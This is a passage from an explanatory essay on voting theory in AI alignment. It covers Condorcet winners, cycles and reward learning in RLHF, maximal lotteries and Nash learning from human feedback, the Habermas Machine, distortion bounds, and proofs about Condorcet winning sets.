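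For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Some response is then unbeaten, as the argument about quotas showed. We give an unbeaten response the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest. If y beats z, we cannot remove z while y is still there, so y always ends up with the higher reward. (Liu and colleagues assume that no two responses tie, but this argument also works when some do.)

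The theorem is about whether rewards that agree with every majority exist, and training may not find them even when they do. The five voters' majority preferences contain no cycle, so rewards of 3 for y3, 2 for y1 and 1 for y2 agree with every majority. Bradley–Terry learning still ranks y1 above y3, the Condorcet winner.

A reward model can still find the Condorcet winner when some of the majority preferences form a cycle. In the example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. No reward function can match all these majorities, but ordinary Bradley–Terry learning would rank the fourth response first because it has the highest Borda score. Its shares against the others add up to 1.56, compared with 1.52, 1.48 and 1.44 for the other three. The only mistakes would be about the responses below it. Liu and colleagues conclude from the high probability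 of cycles on long lists that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences. That is right if the goal is to represent all of them, but a developer who needs one response only has to worry about a cycle at the top.

A more detailed reward model does not remove cycles either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of three responses that beat one another in a cycle, each with two thirds of the votes. The first response has one feature, the second has another, and the third has both. A reward model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three, but it then has to fit all three preferences in the cycle. In both cases, the best the model can do is give all three responses the same reward.

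Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one due to distinctions its features don't capture and the other due to preferences that no single scale can fit. Adding features shrinks the first part and tends to enlarge the second. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Adding features should never make the best possible fit worse, because the reward doesn't have to depend on them, so the intermediate optimum probably reflects how well the rewards could be fitted in practice.

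### When a unanimous preference loses

So far, each response could have its own reward. A real reward model has to score responses nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features, which are numbers that describe each response. In the simplest version, a pretrained language model supplies the features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only these weights.

This restriction can break even the Pareto standard, which Borda's rule and Copeland's rule both satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a trained linear reward can put y above x when every annotator prefers x. The same can happen with any other loss of a broad convex kind, and even if each annotator's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. (Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong parameter value in the proof, but correcting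 it leaves the theorem intact.)

A smaller example than theirs shows how this happens. Suppose responses differ in detail and warmth. Three annotators like both, and care three times as much about warmth as about detail. Two annotators dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Response D is a revision of response C that is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the three | Value to the two | Trained reward |
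|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.002 |

All five annotators prefer D to C. But if we fit a linear Bradley–Terry reward to their votes on all six pairs, the weights are about 0.17 for detail and 0.16 for warmth, and C gets a higher reward than D.

The other five pairs are all 3–2 votes between responses that are far apart, and they largely determine the weights. A modest gap in reward fits a 3–2 vote best, so these pairs keep both weights small. For the unanimous vote for D, the larger the gap, the better the fit. However, C and D are so similar that raising the weight on warmth by a whole point would widen the gap between them by only 0.01, and it would badly worsen the fit for four other pairs. Training therefore leaves the mistake about C and D in place, because correcting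 it would make the overall fit worse.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe this as a limited budget. If the total size of the weights is capped, training uses it on the kinds of difference that are most common or largest in the data, and can put even a single annotator's preferences in the wrong order. Disagreement between annotators has the same effect as a cap, because large weights would produce confident predictions about the pairs they disagree on.

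This mistake matters very little in training, but it can become large when the model is in use, because a linear reward applies the same weights to every response. In the table, C and D are almost identical, their rewards differ by 0.002, and the Condorcet winner, A, still comes first. The proofs by Ge and colleagues and by Hollender and Kraiczy also place the two crucial responses very close together. For example, a new response with −2 for detail and 1 for warmth would differ from C in the same direction as D, but 100 times as much. All five annotators would clearly prefer it to C, but the reward model scores it 0.18 lower.

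The example also violates what Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency, which requires training to return the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. The majority ranking is A, B, D, C, and a linear reward could reproduce it by using the three annotators' own weights, but training returns A, B, C, D.

### Remedies and their limits

Majority labels fix the second failure but not the first. Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels always returns the majority ranking if a linear reward can express it. If none can, training has to go against at least one majority. The labels do not show which majorities were unanimous, so training may go against one of those. This is why no linear rule that uses only majority labels can always respect unanimous preferences.

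Their rule uses both kinds of information to fill the ranking from the top down. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without contradicting an earlier choice or a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The rule meets both standards, and a computer can run it efficiently. However, it assumes that each annotator's ranking fits the linear model, and its guarantee for majorities applies only when a linear reward can express the majority ranking.

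Requiring the reward to be linear can exclude the Condorcet winner. If length is the only feature, a linear reward must rank either the shortest or the longest response first. For the five annotators whose ideal lengths ranged from 100 to 900 words, the Condorcet winner was the 400-word response, which no linear reward on length can rank first. With any number of features, a response whose features are an average of the others' gets the same average of their rewards, so it can't score higher than all of them.

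Nasipuri and colleagues deal with this by allowing an adjustment, called slack, to each response's linear reward. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the feature has a weight of 1. A slack of 1.001 for the middle response raises its reward to 2.001, which puts it first. Their method finds the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, dropping only some of those that form cycles. A Condorcet winner always comes first, even when other responses form a cycle, because it never loses and so none of its wins are part of a cycle.

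The slack only helps with responses that annotators have already ranked, because a new response has no slack. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and use only that part for new responses. On the 2,710 small elections with five voters each, this method violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward.

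Another possible remedy is a more flexible reward function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reward function can still contradict unanimous preferences when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. For polynomials, their proof fixes the degree and then builds a list of responses too complicated for a polynomial of that degree, with eight responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A reward function flexible enough to score every response on the list independently would avoid this problem. The results show that extra flexibility doesn't guarantee a fix, but they don't show that such failures are common, because large reward models are much more flexible than those in the theorems.

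Hollender and Kraiczy also consider changing the data. If the compared responses differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount, no kind of difference can dominate the fit. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward then respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses not in the data. The reward can still go against the majority ranking. Real responses do not vary this evenly, but developers could come closer by choosing which pairs to show annotators or by giving rare kinds of difference more weight.

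Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters even though it may be rare among many annotators, because the voters can also be principles. Some developers compare responses separately on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then combine the results. With only three voters, agreement is common, and a reward model that scores a response higher when it is worse on all three counts is clearly wrong.

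Another approach is to learn each annotator's weights separately and then combine them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that in the linear model, averaging people's weights gives the reward that maximises their total welfare. Averaging also respects unanimous preferences, because if every annotator's weights give x a higher value than y, so do the average weights. In the example above, the average is 0.2 for detail and 1.8 for warmth, which puts D above C. So a linear reward can avoid the failure, which comes from fitting one set of weights to everyone's pooled votes.

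Averaging does not follow majorities, however, because annotators with larger weights have more influence. Two people who care a lot can outweigh three who care a little. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider using the estimated weights to hold a vote between each pair of responses, which prevents people from gaining influence by exaggerating. Both methods require enough data about each annotator to estimate their weights, but most projects collect a few comparisons from each person and pool them.

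### The Habermas Machine

Some systems do hold an election among AI-written texts. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is meant to write a statement that a small group of people who disagree about a political question can endorse.

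Each participant writes down an opinion. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts candidate group statements. A personalised reward model then predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote. The system uses Schulze's method to combine the predicted rankings and select a winner. Participants write critiques of the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with the critiques as additional input.

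Unlike ordinary RLHF, this design uses a personalised reward model that scores responses separately for each person, so disagreement is still visible when the system combines the rankings. Schulze's method then selects the Condorcet winner of those rankings if there is one. It also handles near-identical candidates well, which are likely when one model drafts them all.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. One compared the system with human mediators, each of whom read the opinions of five other participants and wrote a statement for the group. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points after they deliberated with the system. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen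 to be representative of the UK population. An analysis of the texts suggested that the revised statements took account of dissenting views while still reflecting the majority's.

The human mediators were ordinary participants with no professional training, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. The comparison also tested the whole system at once, so we can't tell from it how much Schulze's method contributed, or whether Borda's rule would have done as well. The researchers acknowledge that the system does not check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it. Melanie Garson, an expert on conflict resolution at University College London, raised two other concerns in the *Guardian*. She said that some minorities may be too small to influence the group's statement even though the outcome affects them most, and that people who exchange views through a machine have less chance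 to explain their feelings and develop empathy for each other.

The selected statement is also a Condorcet winner only in a limited sense. The system counts predicted rankings, so a wrong prediction for one or two people in a group of five can change the winner. And the statement has beaten only the other candidates the language model drafted, so the group might prefer one the model never wrote.

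## Should a model vary its response when none wins?

When the top options form a cycle, a majority prefers another option whichever one is chosen. A committee that decides once has to accept this, but a language model answers similar prompts thousands of times, so it can give several responses in chosen proportions. Some set of proportions is always unbeaten, even when every individual response loses to another.

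### A contest between lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over the options. To compare two lotteries, we draw one option from each and take the margin between them. The average margin over many draws is the expected margin. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras, who published it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn, who developed it in 1984.

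Finding a maximal lottery is the same as finding the best way to play a two-player game. Each player chooses an option without seeing the other's choice, and the loser pays the winner the margin between the two options. For the nine voters in the earlier cycle, the game is rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes, since A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1.

Suppose a lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its expected margin is c − 3b against A, 3a − 5c against B, and 5b − a against C. If none of these is negative, then 15b ≥ 3a ≥ 5c ≥ 15b, so 15b = 3a = 5c. A is therefore five times as likely as B, and C is three times as likely as B, which gives probabilities of 5/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 3/9 for C.

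| Rival | Margin if the lottery picks A (5/9) | Margin if it picks B (1/9) | Margin if it picks C (3/9) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| B | +3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +5 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery breaks even against each option, so it also breaks even against every mixture of them. Giving each option an equal chance would not work, because A would beat that lottery by an average of two thirds of a vote.

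### Why an unbeaten lottery always exists

In a cycle, a player who must announce a single option first is at a disadvantage, because the other player can answer with an option that beats it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that if the players may choose lotteries, the best expected result a player can guarantee is the same whether they announce their lottery first or second.

If every lottery lost to some other lottery, whoever announced second would always win. The theorem rules this out, so at least one lottery is unbeaten. There is usually only one, although ties can produce several.

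Maximal lotteries also avoid two problems with Condorcet-consistent rules that pick a single option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* lists both advantages, and each has a short proof.

The first problem was that two groups could each choose the same option but choose a different one when merged. If a lottery is maximal in both groups, its expected margin against any rival is at least zero in each. Margins add when the groups merge, so the lottery is still maximal.

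The second problem was the no-show paradox, in which a voter does better by not voting. Let p be a maximal lottery when a voter takes part and q one when that voter abstains. Then p does at least as well as q when the ballot is counted, and q does at least as well as p when it isn't. The ballot is the only difference between the two counts, so if we draw one option from each lottery, this voter must be at least as likely to prefer the draw from p as the draw from q.

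### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Because this model scores pairs, it can represent a cycle.

The language model is then one player in a game against another language model. Each writes a response, and training looks for the model π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

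maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here P(π over π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from π to one from π′. At the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A share of 60% is a margin of 20 percentage points, so this is the margin game in different units. *Jackpot!* proves that the game's solution is a maximal lottery. This holds even when some people are indifferent, provided that they choose at random. *Jackpot!* describes that assumption as reasonable if developers shuffle the order in which the two responses appear.

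For a short list of responses, a computer can solve the game exactly. Developers cannot list everything a model might write, so they approximate the solution through self-play. The current model writes several responses, the preference model compares them, and training raises the probability of those that win more often. If a model nearly always answered A, then C would win most of its comparisons and become more common. As C became more common, B would win more often, and as B became more common, A would too. When the proportions reach 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, each response wins exactly half of its comparisons with the model's output, and training stops favouring any of them.

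### When the solution is a single response

Liu and colleagues study the case where no two responses tie and the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks to zero. They prove that the solution is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, in which case it is that winner. Otherwise, the solution is a mixture of responses from the Smith set.

Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and a lottery sometimes picks something else. Then x beats the lottery, because x ties with itself and beats every other response. Conversely, if a single response is unbeaten and no two responses tie, it beats every rival, so it is the Condorcet winner.

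The argument for the Smith set is similar. If a lottery sometimes picks responses outside the set, we can compare it with a second lottery that keeps only the part inside the set, scaled up so that the probabilities add to one. The second lottery ties with the inside part of the first and beats the outside part, so the first is not maximal. (If the first lottery lies wholly outside the set, any member of the set beats it.)

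When there are no ties, a mixture needs at least three responses, because the better of two responses would beat a mixture of them. But the mixture doesn't have to include the whole Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which every victory is by two to one. Response A beats only B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats only A. All four are in the Smith set, but the unique solution gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D a probability of zero. D beats A but loses to B and C, so it loses to the mixture on average.

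The three voters who all preferred C to D, even though D was in the Smith set, produced the same pattern of victories, and their maximal lottery also excludes D. A maximal lottery never picks a Pareto-dominated option. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and does at least as well as y against every other option. If a lottery gave y any probability, moving that probability to x would therefore produce a lottery that beats it.

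### Changing the payoff

The game's payoff could be some other function of the share of people who prefer one response to another. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which functions keep the properties above. Let Ψ(t) be the first player's payoff when a share t of people prefer that player's response. If there are no ties and Ψ has no jump at one half, the conditions are as follows.

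| Property | Condition on the payoff |
|---|---|
| Chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) is below Ψ(½) when t is below ½, and at least Ψ(½) when t is above ½ |
| Also mixes responses if there is none | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is never below 2Ψ(½) |
| Always stays within the Smith set | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) always equals 2Ψ(½) |

The last condition means that a win gains as much as the matching defeat loses. A payoff that counts defeats three times as heavily as wins still selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, but can do badly otherwise. Suppose three responses form a cycle with majorities of 80%, and a fourth loses to each of them by 51 to 49. Against an equal mixture of the three, each member of the cycle has one tie, one large win and one large defeat that counts triple, while the fourth has only narrow defeats. The solution under this payoff is to give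 the fourth response every time, although it loses to all the others.

Many payoffs meet the strictest condition, and they can lead to different mixtures. For the nine voters, three such payoffs give these results:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer the response | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Logarithm of the odds, log(t/(1 − t)) | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| Only which response wins | 33% | 33% | 33% |

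The third payoff jumps at one half, but Shi and colleagues show separately that it also keeps the model's responses within the Smith set. The theorems therefore restrict which responses a model may give, but do not specify how often it should give each one.

These conditions also show which errors in a preference model matter. Its estimates of the size of every majority can be wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as they give the correct winner in each of that response's contests. Even this is hard when the contests are close. To stay within the Smith set, the model's two estimates for a pair, one for each response, must also add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this. Developers could fix it by running the model on each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

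### Matching people's preferences in proportion

If 51% of people prefer x to y, Nash learning gives x every time. One might instead want a model to give x 51% of the time and y 49%. When there are more than two responses, Shi and colleagues aim to give each response y with probability proportional to e^(r(y)), where the rewards r come from a Bradley–Terry model that fits the population exactly. In such a population, the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning always gives that response.

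Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff function makes the target the only solution for every Bradley–Terry population, even if the game need not select Condorcet winners. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses could match the target, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

With a small change to its objective, RLHF can train a model to give responses in proportion to annotators' preferences. The standard objective already does this when β is 1 and the starting model writes every response equally often. This goal suits some prompts but not others, since a model that matched annotators' beliefs about the capital of Australia would sometimes wrongly answer Sydney.

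### Experiments with language models

*Jackpot!* tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that had to name red, green or blue as its favourite colour. For each test, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one member of an imaginary population. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a self-play method from the Nash family.

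| Population | RLHF | Nash method |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, with green removed | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Always green | About a third each |

In the first population, blue is the Condorcet winner and red has the highest Borda score. Adding green therefore reverses RLHF's choice but not the Nash method's. In the cycle, the three colours are symmetric, so RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary. The experiment confirms that training can reach the predicted solution when there are three one-word answers and plenty of data on every pair. It is much weaker evidence about long responses, where the preference model has to predict preferences between pairs that nobody has compared.

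A preference model also has to represent cycles efficiently. A model that reads two responses together can represent them, but it needs about K² evaluations to compare K responses. The General Preference Model avoids this by turning each response into a vector and calculating preferences from the vectors. In two dimensions, we can picture the responses as points on a circle, where each beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle, in which each response beats the next with a probability of about 70%.

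In this picture, no fourth response can beat all three. The three vectors add up to zero, so the fourth response's scores against them also add up to zero and cannot all be positive. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that more dimensions help with some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle the model cannot represent together with a response that beats all its members. This is a serious gap, because that response would be the Condorcet winner.

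They add an ordinary reward to the score. If the fourth response has a reward two points higher than the others, it beats all three wherever it is on the circle. They also train the language model in stages, starting with the reward part of the preference model and adding the cyclic part later.

On RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge responses, the combined model improved on both the Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model, by 1.23% in one comparison that used Gemma-2B-it. Huang and colleagues also used it to train a language model, whose best scores on two benchmarks of chat responses were 44.75% (AlpacaEval 2.0) and 46.8% (Arena-Hard). Both were higher than the scores from self-play with either of the older preference models. But in these benchmarks no group of people ranks the same responses, so the results cannot show that the gains come from representing real majority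 cycles. The extra parameters or the staged training could also explain the gains.

### How much people can lose

A method that uses only comparisons does not measure how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much harm this can do. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A person with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to one person at a time. The number s sets how reliably choices follow utilities. When s is 4.6, someone who gets 1 from x and 0 from y chooses x 99% of the time.

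A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means the method always delivers at least half the best achievable average utility.

When s is 4.6, the following population is nearly the worst case. For 5% of people, x is worth 1 and y is worth nothing. For the other 95%, x is worth nothing and y is worth 0.023. The second group prefers y only slightly, so its members choose y about 53% of the time. As a result, y wins 50.1% of all comparisons and is the Condorcet winner, even though the average utility of x is 0.05, which is 2.3 times that of y.

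We can turn this into a limit on every method. Suppose there are many responses like y and only one like x, and we adjust the numbers slightly so that every pair is tied. If each person makes one comparison, nothing in the data shows which response is x, and a random choice will almost certainly miss it. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))

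which is about 2.3 when s is 4.6. Nash learning achieves this limit.

RLHF without a penalty chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most some multiple of s². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) has since lowered the upper bound to exactly twice the limit above, or about 4.7 when s is 4.6. At that value of s, Nash learning guarantees about 43% of the best possible average utility, and RLHF about 21%.

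The difference is much larger with the penalty. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best model that is equally close to the starting model. Nash learning's distortion stays at about s/2, regardless of the starting model and the strength of the penalty. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s, and it has no limit if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently.

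Haghtalab later returned to the question with three other co-authors. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites their reply, *Distortion of AI alignment revisited*, whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The tighter upper bound supports this description when there is no penalty, since RLHF is then at most twice as bad as the best possible guarantee. All these figures describe the worst possible population, so they do not show that Nash learning would make real users better off than RLHF on average.

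### What the lottery decides

Under a maximal lottery, two people who ask the same question may get different responses by chance. This is harmless when a model writes poems, but not when it marks essays or advises people on whether they qualify for a benefit. A developer could draw from the lottery once per user, so that each person always gets the same response to the same question, but different users could still get different responses.

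The usual reply is that a fixed choice from a cycle is also arbitrary and favours the same people every time. Models also vary their wording already. This reply is good for matters of taste but poor for factual questions, where a cycle among annotators means that some of them are wrong and the model should identify which.

The lottery is also unbeaten only until a response is drawn. If it picks B for the nine voters, six of them would rather have had A. Whichever response the model gives, a majority would prefer another, so anyone who objects to overriding a majority will still object.

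Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority views, but the lottery does this unreliably. It gives C three times as often as B, although only two of the nine voters rank C first and three rank B first. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery never gives any other response, even if the winner has only 51% support in every contest. A winner is likely on the short lists that developers usually collect, so Nash learning would often give a single response there. It preserves variety when majorities form a cycle, but people can be deeply divided without such a cycle.

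Near-copies cause less trouble for the lottery than for Borda's rule. Exact copies share the probability of the original, and a copy that everyone ranks just below the original gets none. But Halpern and colleagues point out that an approximate copy can change the lottery no matter how close it is to the original.

Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer x to y, so a model always gives x. Someone adds a paraphrase of y that two of the 51 like slightly more than x. The paraphrase beats x by 51 to 49 but loses to the original y by 60 to 40, so each response now loses to one other. The lottery gives x 83% of the time and the two versions of y about 8% each. If most people preferred the paraphrase to the original, it would be the Condorcet winner and x would never appear. A developer could defend both changes, since a majority prefers the paraphrase to x. But when contests are this close, a model that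 generates enough paraphrases is likely to find one that wins.

### What the penalty changes

In practice, Nash learning also penalises models for moving away from the starting model, so the theorems about Condorcet winners and the Smith set no longer hold exactly. If there are only two responses, x and y, and a share p of people prefer x, training multiplies the ratio of x's probability to y's by e^(β(p − ½)), where a larger β again means a weaker penalty.

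Suppose β is 10 and the starting model writes x and y equally often. A 60% majority for x raises its probability to 73%, but a 51% majority raises it only to 52.5%. The penalty therefore partly answers the complaint that a response preferred by a bare majority gets all the probability. However, it also lets the starting model's probabilities affect the result, though no annotator voted for them. If that model was 100 times less likely to write x than y, a 60% majority for x would need a β of 46 to make the two equally common. Even a unanimous preference for x would need a β of about 9.

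### A leader and a follower

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids the randomness by having the players move in turn. A leader writes a response, then a follower reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. Training rewards the leader for responses that do well even against the follower's best reply. The method is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

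Without a penalty, there is always a solution in which the leader gives a single response. In that solution the leader chooses as minimax does, picking the response whose worst defeat is smallest. This is the Condorcet winner if there is one, and A for the nine voters.

The leader also has the same weakness as minimax. In the earlier example with 11 voters, it would choose D, which narrowly lost to every other option. A maximal lottery would never choose D, because D is outside the Smith set.

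The follower partly makes up for this, because a user who dislikes the first response can ask for a revision. For the nine voters, the follower would replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, so everyone would see their favourite within three responses. Three independent draws from the maximal lottery would include all three options only 12% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues see this as the main practical advantage, since developers train a model on many people's preferences but each response has to suit one user.

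The experiments used language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The leader performed about as well as a model trained with Nash learning, while the follower consistently did better than both RLHF and Nash learning. The follower also improved responses from other models without further training. But it had a draft to work from, so its advantage may come mostly from revising rather than from a better way of combining people's preferences.

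## Can a short list do what no single response can?

A user can get more than one response to choose from by asking for a revision, or a model could show several at once. When majority preferences among responses form a cycle, then for any single response the model gives, a majority prefers some alternative. But if the model gives a list, there may be no alternative that a majority prefers to everything on it.

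In 2011, Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine proposed the Condorcet winning set, a set of options for which no majority prefers the same outside option to every member. A Condorcet winner is a Condorcet winning set with one member.

For the nine voters whose preferences form a cycle, any two of the three options are enough, because no majority prefers the third option to both. Only two voters prefer C to both A and B, only three prefer B to both A and C, and only four prefer A to both B and C. The same is true of any three-option cycle, because the third option loses to one of the two, so only a minority can prefer it to both.

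### A list can leave out the Condorcet winner

C is the Condorcet winner for the 21 voters in the first example, but A and B together are a Condorcet winning set, because only six voters prefer C to both. Nobody prefers D to both, since everyone prefers B to D.

This list omits the Condorcet winner, C, and includes an option that 13 voters rank last. But if each voter can take whichever of the two listed options they prefer, 15 voters get their favourite and the other six get their second choice. If C were the only option, only six would get their favourite.

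Each member of the Smith set must beat every outside option, which a Condorcet winning set does not require. The Smith set is always a Condorcet winning set, because if an outside option loses to one member, no majority can prefer it to every member. However, the Smith set can include every option, whereas Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024) proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* that there is always a Condorcet winning set of at most six options.

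### How long the list has to be

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine found a simple way to build a list. If no two options tie, some option beats at least half of the others. We put it on the list, cross out everything it beats, and repeat with the options that remain. Every option we cross out loses to something on the list, so no majority prefers it to the whole list. The finished list has at most two options out of six, three out of 14 and six out of 64.

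The number of voters also limits how long the list needs to be. If the list contains the favourites of more than half the voters, those voters prefer nothing outside it. Two responses are therefore always enough for a panel of three annotators, and three for a panel of five, however many responses a model could write. But a list chosen this way may not suit the population the annotators came from.

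With many voters and many options, neither argument gives a short list. The first limit on the list's length that holds for any number of voters and options was 32, which follows from a 2020 paper by Zhihao Jiang, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang. Charikar and colleagues reduced it to six, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) lowered it to five.

Two responses are not always enough. Suppose there are three kinds of response, A, B and C, with five versions of each. Each voter ranks the kinds A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Within every kind, the voter ranks the versions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or in a rotation of that order, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. There is one voter for each of the 15 combinations of these orders.

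If both responses on the list are of kind A, ten of the 15 voters prefer any response of kind C to both. If the list is A1 and B1, 12 voters prefer A5 to A1, and ten prefer kind A to kind B. Eight voters have both preferences, so a majority prefers A5 to both responses on the list. The same reasoning rules out every other pair. A list with one response of each kind works, because at most four voters prefer any given outside response to all three.

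Christian Geist used a computer to find a smaller example, with six voters and six options. It depends on the stricter definition used in most of this research, which requires that fewer than half the voters prefer any given outside option to the list. The definition above also allows exactly half. The two definitions agree when the number of voters is odd.

Nobody has found an election that needs four options. The research group Epoch AI lists finding one as an open problem, and its page *Condorcet Winning Sets* reports that Charikar and colleagues conjecture that three always suffice. In October 2026, *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) still called it an open question whether three or four always suffice.

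### Why five options are enough

*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a shorter version of Song, Nguyen and Lin's proof. The proof draws the list at random from a lottery over the options, which is usually not a maximal lottery.

The proof measures how much a voter likes an option by the probability that the voter prefers it to a random draw from the lottery. We can call this the option's standing with that voter. Suppose the lottery picks A, B, C and D with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 10% and 40%, and a voter ranks them in that order. B's standing is 50%, because the lottery picks C or D half the time. A's standing is 80%, C's is 40% and D's is zero.

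We choose a threshold t between 0 and 1 and call a standing high if it is above t. For the proof, we need a lottery for which no option has a high standing with more than a fraction 1 − t of the voters.

For any lottery and any one voter, a randomly drawn option has a high standing with probability at most 1 − t, just as at most a tenth of a class can score higher than nine tenths of it. So on average, a drawn option has a high standing with at most a fraction 1 − t of the voters, though some options could be well above this average.

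To prevent this, we could move all the probability to the leading options, those that have a high standing with the most voters. But that changes the standings, so different options might then lead. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that an equilibrium exists, shows that some lottery gives probability only to the options that lead under that same lottery. These options all have a high standing with the same share of voters, and no option has a high standing with a larger share. The average over the lottery therefore equals this largest share. Since the average is at most 1 − t, the largest share is too.

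The list consists of k options drawn independently from this lottery. It covers a voter if every option they prefer to all k has a high standing with them.

To see how often a single draw covers a voter, we can arrange the options along a line of length one, from the voter's least favourite to their favourite, and give each a width equal to its probability. Drawing from the lottery is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and an option's standing is the position of its left edge. The point lies beyond t with probability 1 − t. If it does, every option the voter prefers to the drawn one starts beyond that point, so its standing is above t and the draw covers the voter.

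A draw therefore fails to cover a given voter with probability at most t, and all k draws fail with probability at most t^k. The expected share of uncovered voters is at most t^k, so at least one list leaves at most that share uncovered.

If a voter prefers an outside option to everything on this list, either the list does not cover that voter, or the option has a high standing with them. At most t^k of the voters are uncovered, and the option has a high standing with at most 1 − t of them. The share of voters who prefer it to the whole list is therefore at most

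1 − t + t^k

Raising t makes 1 − t smaller but t^k larger. For k = 5, the best t is about 0.67, which gives 33% plus 13%, or about 46.5% in total. That is less than half, so the list is a Condorcet winning set.

For k = 4, the total is lowest when t is about 0.63. The two parts are then about 37% and 16%, and the total is 52.8%. Since this is more than half, the argument doesn't rule out that a small majority prefers some outside option to the best list of four.

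This does not mean that such an option exists. The proof adds the sizes of the two groups of voters as if nobody belonged to both, and its independent draws can pick the same option twice, which wastes a place on the list. A more careful choice of four options might always work.

The formula also bounds how badly shorter lists can do. The table compares these bounds with the worst cases researchers have constructed, in which an outside option's share gets arbitrarily close to 2/(k + 1).

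| Options on the list | Worst known share for an outside option | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | approaches 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 3 | approaches 50% | 61.5% |
| 4 | approaches 40% | 52.8% |
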